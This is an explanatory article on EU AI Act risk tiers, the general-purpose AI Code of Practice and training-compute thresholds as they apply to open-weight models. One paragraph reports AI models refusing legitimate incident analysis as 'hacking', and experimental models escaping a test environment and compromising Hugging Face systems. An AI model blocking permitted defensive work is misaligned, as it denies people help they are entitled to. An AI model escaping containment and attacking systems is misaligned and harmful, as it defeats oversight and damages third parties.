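# Risk tiers and voluntary codes in AI regulation, and how they apply to open models

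## Risk tiers, industry codes and downloadable models

Governments regulate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, mainly through risk-based classification and voluntary codes. Risk-based classification sorts AI into tiers and attaches heavier duties to the higher ones. A voluntary code is a set of promises that developers make about how they will build, test and release their models. Some codes are backed by law, while others depend only on developers' goodwill. Both instruments mostly rely on the developer keeping control of its model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they sell access to models they run themselves. Developers of open-weight models give up that control by publishing the model as a set of files that anyone can download, change and run without asking.

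### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by running enormous amounts of text through it. At each step, the model predicts the next piece of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The final weights store what the model has learned.

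Training a large model is expensive, but copying the result costs almost nothing. Mistral, a French developer, needed roughly two months and 4,000 Nvidia processors to train its flagship, Mistral Large 4, as Franzen reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, in October 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the whole model fits in the memory of two high-end Apple desktop computers.

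Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, usually at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own correspondence so that it writes letters in the house style. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that the developer built in deliberately, including safeguards.

Safeguards are the measures a developer or host takes to stop people from using a model to cause harm. Some are built into the weights, as when the developer trains the model to refuse requests for help breaking into a company's network. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. Other safeguards are part of the service that delivers the model, such as a filter that screens each question and answer.

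A filter of that sort is not part of the downloaded weights. Trained refusals are, but whoever downloads the model can train them away, in some cases within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models*. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. A refusal rate like Mistral's therefore describes the model as Mistral released it and is no guide to the versions other people make from it.

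### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

Most people use AI models without downloading the weights. They type into a website, or their software sends a request through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The model runs on a host's computers, which send back the answer. The developer of a closed model doesn't release the weights, so customers can use the model only through services the developer controls. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works on AI governance at the open-model developer Reflection AI, compares using a closed model to renting and downloading the weights to owning.

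The host's control over the model matters most for regulation. A host can monitor use because every request passes through its machines, so it can keep records and look for signs of abuse. It can block users who break the rules. Because every copy of the model is on its own servers, it can patch them all at once, or switch the model off if a problem is serious enough.

The publisher of weights has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. An article in Just Security points out that the original developer cannot monitor a model that runs on other people's hardware. The developer also cannot recall the model, since there is no "kill switch" (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

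The Chinese developer DeepSeek both hosts models and publishes their weights, and one of its routine announcements shows how the two roles differ. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) told customers that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September it would send every request for its hosted V4-Pro model to a newer one, V4.1-Flash, with no action needed on their part. The motive was commercial, since the new model was better and cheaper to run, but a host could retire a dangerous model in the same way. Anyone running V4-Pro from downloaded weights was unaffected and could keep using it indefinitely.

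A publisher has some weaker options. It can take the files down from its own page, though other people may already have copied them elsewhere. It can release a corrected version, though users of the old one need not switch. It can also write conditions into the licence, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that these are very effective, because Meta's earlier open-weight models were allegedly used in Chinese military work even though the licence prohibited it.

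When a developer gives up control, some of it passes to other companies. Meta lists Together AI, Fireworks AI and several more as services that run Muse Spark Open for paying customers. Each can log requests and cut off an abuser on its own machines, much as Meta could if it were the only host. An abuser who loses one account can open another elsewhere, or buy the hardware to run the model without a host.

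### From hosted access to full publication

"Open-weight" and "open-source" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence. An open-source model comes under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Some definitions require more than a licence. In science and software, as Özcan and colleagues explain, open source has traditionally included the materials needed to understand and rebuild a work, and many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code. Legal tests differ from these definitions, and the EU's test affects which duties a developer can avoid.

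Licences vary among current models. The October update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash carries the MIT licence, a short software licence that permits nearly everything, including commercial use and resale. Muse Spark Open comes under Meta's own licence "with limited commercial terms", which lets many developers, but not all, use it free of charge, so it is open-weight but not open-source.

Release is also a matter of degree. At the closed end, a developer offers only hosted access. Meta does this with Muse Wonder, which is more advanced than Muse Spark Open and which the company wants to keep proprietary, as Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

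A developer can also host a model first and publish the weights later. When Mistral put Large 4 on its own service on 6 October 2026, it set the release of the weights for 27 October and planned to spend the three weeks between testing the model with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities. During that period Mistral had all the controls of a host and could still have changed its mind about releasing the weights. But it kept training the model throughout the preview, and the version it released had markedly better coding scores than the one that entered preview. Anyone relying on a staged release as a safety check would need to know which version the testers saw. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, took a similar route with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced immediate hosted access and said the weights would follow by 4 November, and TechNode's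 *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November.

Developers further along the scale publish more than weights. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its model Beam with its post-training recipes (Deutscher, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, 2026). Post-training is the later stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The most open releases include the weights, all the code and the training data. Outsiders can rebuild a model from scratch, or examine what it learned from, only at this level of openness.

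Publishing the weights is the step on this scale that matters most for safety. Data and code help people understand a model, but the weights alone are enough to run and alter it, and a developer cannot undo their release.

### Who publishes open models, and why

In September 2026 Hedlin wrote that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and named GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Western companies then released several of their own that autumn. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October and Reflection AI published Beam a day later. Mistral followed with Large 4 at the end of the month, and Amazon with Ergo on 1 December.

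The Chinese models have kept most of their lead. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on eight of the nine public benchmarks, and Ergo came first on the ninth and on three private tests that Amazon designed. The order changes fast. In October, Mistral presented Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding, but five weeks later it trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and GLM-5.3 on all four public coding tests in Amazon's table. The best open models now come close to the best closed ones. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked above it on one widely used index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

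The most obvious reason to use such models is cost. Moonshot's own service charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 at launch, and once the weights are public, any company with the hardware can compete to run the model for less. According to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), many American companies are already adopting Chinese open models because they are cheaper. On the supply side, Amazon launched Ergo alongside a new chip and computing system, and *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) treats the two together as a bid to offer businesses far cheaper AI. Amazon rents out computers, so it has an obvious interest in models that anyone may run on them.

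Privacy matters most to organisations that may not send their data to anyone else. A hospital or a defence ministry can run a downloaded model on its own machines. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, names healthcare and national security as sectors where this matters. Access to the weights also lets researchers test a developer's safety claims themselves and lets students practise fine-tuning on a capable model.

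Another reason to use downloadable models is independence from suppliers, especially foreign ones. Kostanyan cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three companies account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of hosted language models. Any of the three can raise prices, change its terms or withdraw a model. Mistral sells Large 4 to European customers as "sovereign AI", trained on European infrastructure. Ukraine chose Gemma, an open-weight model from the American company Google, as the basis for its national language model. Google cannot take back weights that have already been downloaded. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report also explained the choice in terms of sovereignty, which the contributor defined as owning the layer where one adapts the model.

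Users who rely on a host may also have to rely on its safeguards. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Kostanyan recounts that when Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading proprietary models refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards classified the work as hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Kostanyan's employer sells open models and he tells the story as an argument for them. It does show a drawback of safeguards that users cannot adjust, although an attacker could use an open model just as freely as the staff did.

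Kostanyan accepts that nobody can recall published weights, and proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. This is a fairer test than asking whether anyone could misuse the model at all. But every open release becomes part of what already exists, so the total risk can climb over many releases even if each one adds little.

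### The European instruments

The EU has both risk tiers and a code, which work together. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to risk and places many of them on the provider, the person or company it holds responsible for a model or system on the EU market. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The strictest of these rules apply to a top tier of models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models).

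*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025, "the Code"), drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with those rules. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few that provide systemic-risk models.

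The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It also chairs the taskforce where the Code's signatories work on applying the Code consistently.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that declines must still obey the Act and show by some other means that it does. The Commission encourages providers to sign by offering less paperwork and more legal certainty.

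Publishing the weights affects some of these duties far more than others. A provider can document how it trained a model whether or not the weights are public, but it can monitor for misuse only when the model runs on its own servers. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges this difficulty and encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Testing is partly affected, because a provider can test its own version thoroughly and still know little about the versions that others will make. American and Chinese rules impose different duties and enforce them differently, but they raise the same question of which requirements still work once anyone can download the model and the developer no longer controls it.

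## Risk tiers based on what a system is used for

The AI Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers by what they are used for. Under the Act, a system is a model combined with whatever makes it usable, such as a user interface. The same language model can run inside a chatbot, a spam filter and a tool that assesses asylum claims, and the Act treats these as separate systems in different tiers.

### The four tiers

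The European Commission describes four tiers. The Act bans a short list of practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and most uses of AI to read employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems may go on the market only after their provider has shown that they meet a long list of requirements. A third group carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and not a human. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which made up an estimated 85% of the total when the Commission was preparing its proposal.

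| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring, "nudification" apps | No sale or use in the EU | 2 February 2025; nudification ban from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | Ranking job applicants, AI in medical devices | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
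| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfake generators | Tell users, label deepfakes, mark AI output | 2 August 2026; marking by older generative systems from 2 December 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | None | n/a |

A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a machine (Annex I), or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The system must match a specific use listed within one of these areas, so a police force's tool for booking meeting rooms is not high-risk just because the police use it. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that match a listed use but pose no significant risk.

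The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products, but the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The EU therefore postponed both dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission had wanted the rules to start when the standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. Members of the European Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 August 2028 as the last main milestone.

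### How intended purpose decides the tier

Annex III lists uses, but a provider has to know its system's tier before anyone uses it. The Act therefore relies on the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12), as quoted by the law firm Freshfields, defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". Evidence of that purpose includes the instructions for use, sales materials, the provider's public statements and technical documentation.

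Providers could easily abuse use-based tiers if they could avoid the high-risk tier by disclaiming high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to prevent this. On the law firm Freshfields' reading, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to keep a system out of the tier. For example, a company that advertises a chatbot with testimonials from recruiters cannot then rule out recruitment in its terms. Gowling WLG, another law firm, adds that the provider of a system with many possible uses must describe them.

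A language model published as bare weights does not fit this scheme, because it is a component rather than a complete system and its publisher may have no purpose in mind beyond producing useful text. Someone could use the same file to write birthday poems or to decide who gets a loan. Regulators would put the model in the lowest tier if they went by its declared purpose, and in the highest if they went by every possible use. The Act avoids this choice by giving general-purpose models a separate tier, based on training compute and capability.

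The difference between a model and a system can be small. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, suggest that the high-risk rules could be read as covering only systems, which would let a researcher publish a model's weights without meeting those rules. But a demonstration on a web page could count as a system, and many publishers put one beside the download link.

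### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a Dutch recruitment company downloads DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, fine-tunes it on past applications, builds a tool that ranks candidates for each vacancy, and sells the tool to employers.

Annex III covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the tool is high-risk. A human recruiter reads the ranking and makes the final decision, but according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification. Human oversight is instead one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The exception in Article 6(3) does not apply because it excludes systems that profile people, and scoring candidates on their personal histories is profiling. The company also could not avoid this classification by having one model summarise each CV and another score the summary. The compliance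 vendor Secure Privacy reads the draft guidelines as treating such a combination as one system.

DeepSeek supplied a component, but the recruitment company is the system's provider because it gave the system a purpose and sold it under its own name. The employers who buy the tool are "deployers", the Act's term for those who use a system under their own authority. They must use it as the provider intended.

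Article 25 covers a related case, in which somebody changes the purpose of a finished system. If the company had bought a general office assistant and turned it into a ranking tool, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's maker would no longer count as that system's provider. An employer whose staff paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a shortlist could become a provider in the same way, probably without noticing.

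#### What the company must document

The company must run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. Its technical file must cover the design, the data and the steps taken against bias. The company must also build in logging and human oversight, write instructions for employers, and put the tool through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. It may attach the CE mark, register the tool in an EU database and start selling only after completing these steps. It must keep the documentation for ten years. The official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows smaller companies to fill in a simplified form.

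Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the Act's accuracy requirements oblige providers to report how well a system performs for specific persons as well as on average. Models with almost the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals, so an applicant whom one model rejects might have got an interview under another. The researchers propose that providers train several comparable models, measure how much they disagree about each person, and make the results available to deployers.

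Having the weights makes this easier. The Dutch company can fine-tune V4.1-Flash ten times with small variations and see which applicants' ranks change a lot. It can't repeat DeepSeek's original training, so the test would miss any disagreement that arises at that stage, but it would at least show employers which rankings to check again.

#### What the company can learn from the publisher

The company is formally entitled to help from its suppliers. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs in order to comply. A supplier is exempt if it publishes its tool or component under an open-source licence, unless what it publishes is a general-purpose AI model. The publisher of an open language model therefore appears to need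 an agreement with the company, although the publisher of an open-source library for reading PDF files does not.

It is hard to see how a written agreement would work in practice, because it needs two parties who know about each other, and DeepSeek has no record of what a stranger does with a downloaded file. DeepSeek offers the model "as is" under an MIT licence. The company can write to DeepSeek but has little leverage if it gets no reply. Read literally, Article 25(4) binds both sides, so the lack of a reply could put the company itself in breach of the Act. Model providers have a separate duty to inform those who build on their models, but that duty has its own open-source exemption.

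The buyer of the office assistant would be slightly better off. The Omnibus rewrote Article 25(2) so that the original provider of a repurposed system must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and any cautious publisher will include that disclaimer. The disclaimer releases the provider from helping others who turn its system into a high-risk one, even though it may not keep the provider's own product out of the high-risk tier.

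On its own, the company can find out quite a lot about how the model behaves but very little about how it was trained. It can run thousands of test applications through the model, changing only the name or the gender, and measure how the results differ. It can also keep the version it tested for as long as it likes, which a customer of a hosted service cannot count on. But it cannot inspect the training data if DeepSeek hasn't published them. The Act sets quality criteria for the data used to develop high-risk systems, and the company can vouch only for the data it added itself.

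The choice of supplier also affects who supervises the tool. If the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the system, the Omnibus generally gives the AI Office exclusive authority. The Dutch company built its tool on someone else's model, so the national authority supervises it. Open models encourage this division of labour, so much of the supervision of systems built on them will fall to the 27 member states.

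### The exemption for open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they involve prohibited practices, are high-risk or have transparency duties. The exemption therefore covers only systems in the bottom tier, on which the Act imposes almost nothing. If the Dutch company gave its ranking tool away under the MIT licence, the tool would still be high-risk. An open-source image generator must still mark its output as AI-generated, although anyone who runs a copy may be able to delete the step that adds the mark.

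This exemption applies to systems. General-purpose models have a separate exemption, with different conditions and more practical value, and qualifying for one does not mean qualifying for the other. DeepSeek's licence for its weights does not affect the risk tier of a product that someone else builds with them.

### The nudification ban and open image models

The Act's newest prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of up to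 €140,000.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended for making such material, such as an app marketed for undressing people in photographs, whether the model inside it is open or closed. Whatever the provider's intention, a general image generator is also illegal if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, getting it takes no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Here lawmakers went beyond intended purpose, since almost no maker of a general image tool would name making such material as a purpose.

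*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains what lawmakers count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering the output and detecting abuse. Only the first two remain in the weights after a download. The recitals partly allow for this. They suggest reporting channels for providers who keep effective control of a system. When users get round the safeguards, the provider owes only corrections that are reasonable given its method of release ("such as open-source releases").

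Much will therefore depend on the words "significant technical modification". Suppose a developer publishes an image generator with a filter that blocks nudity. If a user can switch the filter off by deleting one line of code, the developer has probably not done enough. If the developer removed all nude images from the training data, and a user has to collect thousands of new ones and fine-tune the model on them, the developer has probably done enough. The case is harder to judge when one skilled user does the fine-tuning and shares the result as a small add-on file that everybody else can load in a minute, because the modification took significant work to make but is trivial to use. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

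The ban covers AI systems, and weights alone may not count as one, so a developer who publishes only the weights could argue that it has not placed a system on the market. The recitals' mention of open-source releases shows that lawmakers expected the ban to apply to at least some open publishers, but it does not settle where a model ends and a system begins.

Before the EU adopted the ban, the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch supported it but warned against holding open-source developers responsible for every misuse (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). It argued that if a third party removes a model's safeguards while building something new, that third party should be liable. This is fair to the original developer, but it makes enforcement depend on finding the third party, who may be an anonymous user of a file-sharing site.

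Even a third party whom the authorities can find may fall outside the Act. "Placing on the market" requires a commercial activity. Supplying something free of charge can qualify, but Wernick and Meding note that EU product law does not normally count occasional supplies by hobbyists. They favour a broad reading of "commercial" that includes professional activity, but even that would exclude somebody who shares an add-on for fun. The ban on use applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who downloads an open image model and makes fake nudes of a classmate may well be committing a crime under national law, but the AI Act does not cover this.

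The European Commission first targeted companies that help users find the apps. On the day the ban took effect, it sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It used a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. This could reduce harm considerably, because most people who want such a tool will look for an app rather than set up an image model themselves, but it does not affect people who already have the model files.

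### Should the law regulate uses only?

Some of these problems would disappear if the law regulated only the use of models, rather than their publication. A good argument for this is that risk depends on details of use. For a model that ranks job applicants, these include the vacancy, the applicants and how much the employer trusts the ranking. The model's publisher knows none of these things, but the company that builds the hiring tool knows them or can find out. A use-based law would also leave most harmless applications unregulated.

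Leading machine learning conferences encourage scientists to publish their code and models with their papers, but the EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research covers developing a system and using it for that research, and does not mention publishing it. Wernick and Meding fear that a university group that uploads a system could take on the duties of a commercial provider without the money or lawyers to meet them. They accept that enforcement against universities is unlikely, but worry that cautious legal departments will tell researchers not to publish. They want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. They also concede that some systems may be too dangerous to release freely, even for science, but argue that rules written for product manufacturers are a poor way to identify them.

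Regulating only uses relies on users to come forward. Annex III mostly covers the activities of institutions such as schools, employers, banks, police forces and courts. They have addresses and reputations, and a regulator can inspect them. A fraudster who uses an open model to impersonate a bank will not carry out a conformity assessment. Adding fraud or hacking to the list of high-risk uses would not help, because both are already illegal and the people who commit them do not register.

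Regulating the use is the better approach for recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, and it works about as well with open models as with closed ones. For deliberate misuse, it leaves only criminal law, which acts after the harm and only when the police can identify the culprit. Any earlier intervention has to target the companies that host and distribute models or the developers who publish them. That burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and it is hard to justify for a small model that gives a criminal no new abilities. It is easier to justify for the most capable models, and the EU places its heaviest model-level duties on these, whatever their eventual use.

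## Risk tiers based on training compute and capability

The first draft of the AI Act, which the European Commission published in 2021, sorted AI only by use and had no tier for models. EU governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament followed in June 2023 with duties for developers of what it called foundation models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules for models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the final Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

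Capability is hard to measure, especially before a model is trained, so lawmakers used training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Developers can estimate it before training starts because they have to book the computers.

### Which models are general-purpose

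The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers cannot easily check their models against this definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

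The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because training a model with a billion parameters (essentially weights) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model reaches the threshold, as two of the Commission's examples show. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it.

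The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it can do just one thing. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The test still covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models over the threshold and another 126 that might be.

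### The presumption of systemic risk

The top tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, even if they publish the weights.

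A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so a notification may arrive months before there is a model to test. The notification must give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it. Early notice is especially valuable for an open-weight model, because the regulator learns of it while the developer still has the only copy.

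If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep counting training compute. The European Commission treats every version that one provider derives from the same large training run as a single model, so later training adds to the total. If a developer publishes weights that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve them, the model moves into the top tier after the earlier version is already public.

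The same rule can also delay a provider's duties. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make a model comply if they placed it on the EU market before 2 August 2025. A release with a new name may legally be the same model as an older one, so the Commission accepts that the later deadline can cover something released today. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the later deadline applies, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

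### How a provider can contest its classification

A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the top tier despite its compute. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The top-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

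The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. A model that was among the best in 2024 could therefore have a good case in 2026 without having changed.

Safeguards are not a valid reason to exclude a model from the top tier. In the Commission's view, a model that could cause large-scale harm still poses a systemic risk after its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals count only as a way of meeting the duties that come with the classification. This approach is right for open-weight models in particular, since a model could otherwise leave the top tier because of safeguards that its users can remove.

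### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the top tier even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who first met shortly before August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. For models that power AI agents, the Commission says autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

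Annex XIII also covers a model's reach. It presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and it lists the number of registered end-users as a separate criterion. These figures are easy to collect for a hosted service, where every customer has an account. They are a poor measure of an open-weight model's reach, because nobody has to register with the developer to run a copy. Download counts are a weak substitute, since one company may download a file once and serve a million customers with it, while another's software may download the same file every night. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, has published a study of reach as a criterion, alongside others on compute, generality and capability.

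Designation can also come too late, because a designated provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. If a model was trained with little compute, officials will often have no reason to examine it until the benchmark results are out, and an open developer may publish the results and the weights on the same day. The Commission can then require the provider to assess the risks, but the assessment can no longer stop the release. A provider that wants its designation reversed must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

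### How to estimate training compute

The Commission lets providers choose their own method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The simplest method uses two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

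The worked examples below use two old open-weight models whose training is well documented. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models, from July 2024, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for the largest version of Llama 3.1.

| Model | N | D | 6 × N × D | Compared with 10^25 |
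|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | About a third |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times |

Meta's own figure for Llama's training compute is also 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta released the model in July 2024, so it has until August 2027 to comply.

Counting only active parameters makes a large difference for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The Commission's guidelines give a formula that uses total parameters, but only for dense models. Applying it to DeepSeek-V3 by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which would put the model well inside the top tier.

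The second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's main training run, on chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. For the two methods to agree, the chips must have run at about 35% of their peak speed, which is normal for a large training run.

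The same method gives a less certain answer for a 2026 model. Franzen reported that Mistral Large 4 was trained on 4,000 Nvidia processors for roughly two months, which supplies two of the four numbers. If the chips had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% of it, the total would be about 8 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Newer Nvidia chips are more than twice as fast and would bring the total to about 1.9 × 10^25. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run therefore can't tell which tier the model belongs in.

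#### What the total must include

Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. If a provider has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and research that only informed its engineers.

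The training compute total excludes compute spent on generating synthetic data if the data are publicly accessible. Read literally, this lets an open developer lower its total by publishing the data. The Commission excludes this compute because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other data on the internet, but publishing a dataset does not reduce what it contributes to the model's capabilities.

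### A capable model with a small compute bill

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the threshold, so the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk, and DeepSeek had no duty to notify anyone about it. Yet it was one of the best open-weight models of its time. In DeepSeek's tests, it solved 90.2% of a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 73.8% for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with more than eleven times as much compute. DeepSeek then used V3's base version to build R1, the reasoning model that caused a brief fall in technology shares in January 2025.

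The compute test therefore put Llama 3.1 in the top tier and left out DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model. Under the Act, Meta could contest Llama 3.1's classification, and the Commission could designate DeepSeek-V3 for the top tier. Both remedies require somebody to examine the model's actual capabilities, which the compute threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

Training compute still makes sense as a first filter, provided that the Commission designates capable models that fall below the threshold. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one at present, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. Capability tests require an existing model, and a developer who wanted to avoid the top tier could train a model to do badly on them. Compute use can be checked against bills and server logs.

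### Where compute misleads

#### Efficient training

The threshold is fixed, but better data, better training methods and designs such as mixture of experts keep increasing the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute. Lawmakers chose 10^25 in 2023 with that year's models in mind. Developers have since learned to build much more capable models below the threshold, and models just above it no longer stand out.

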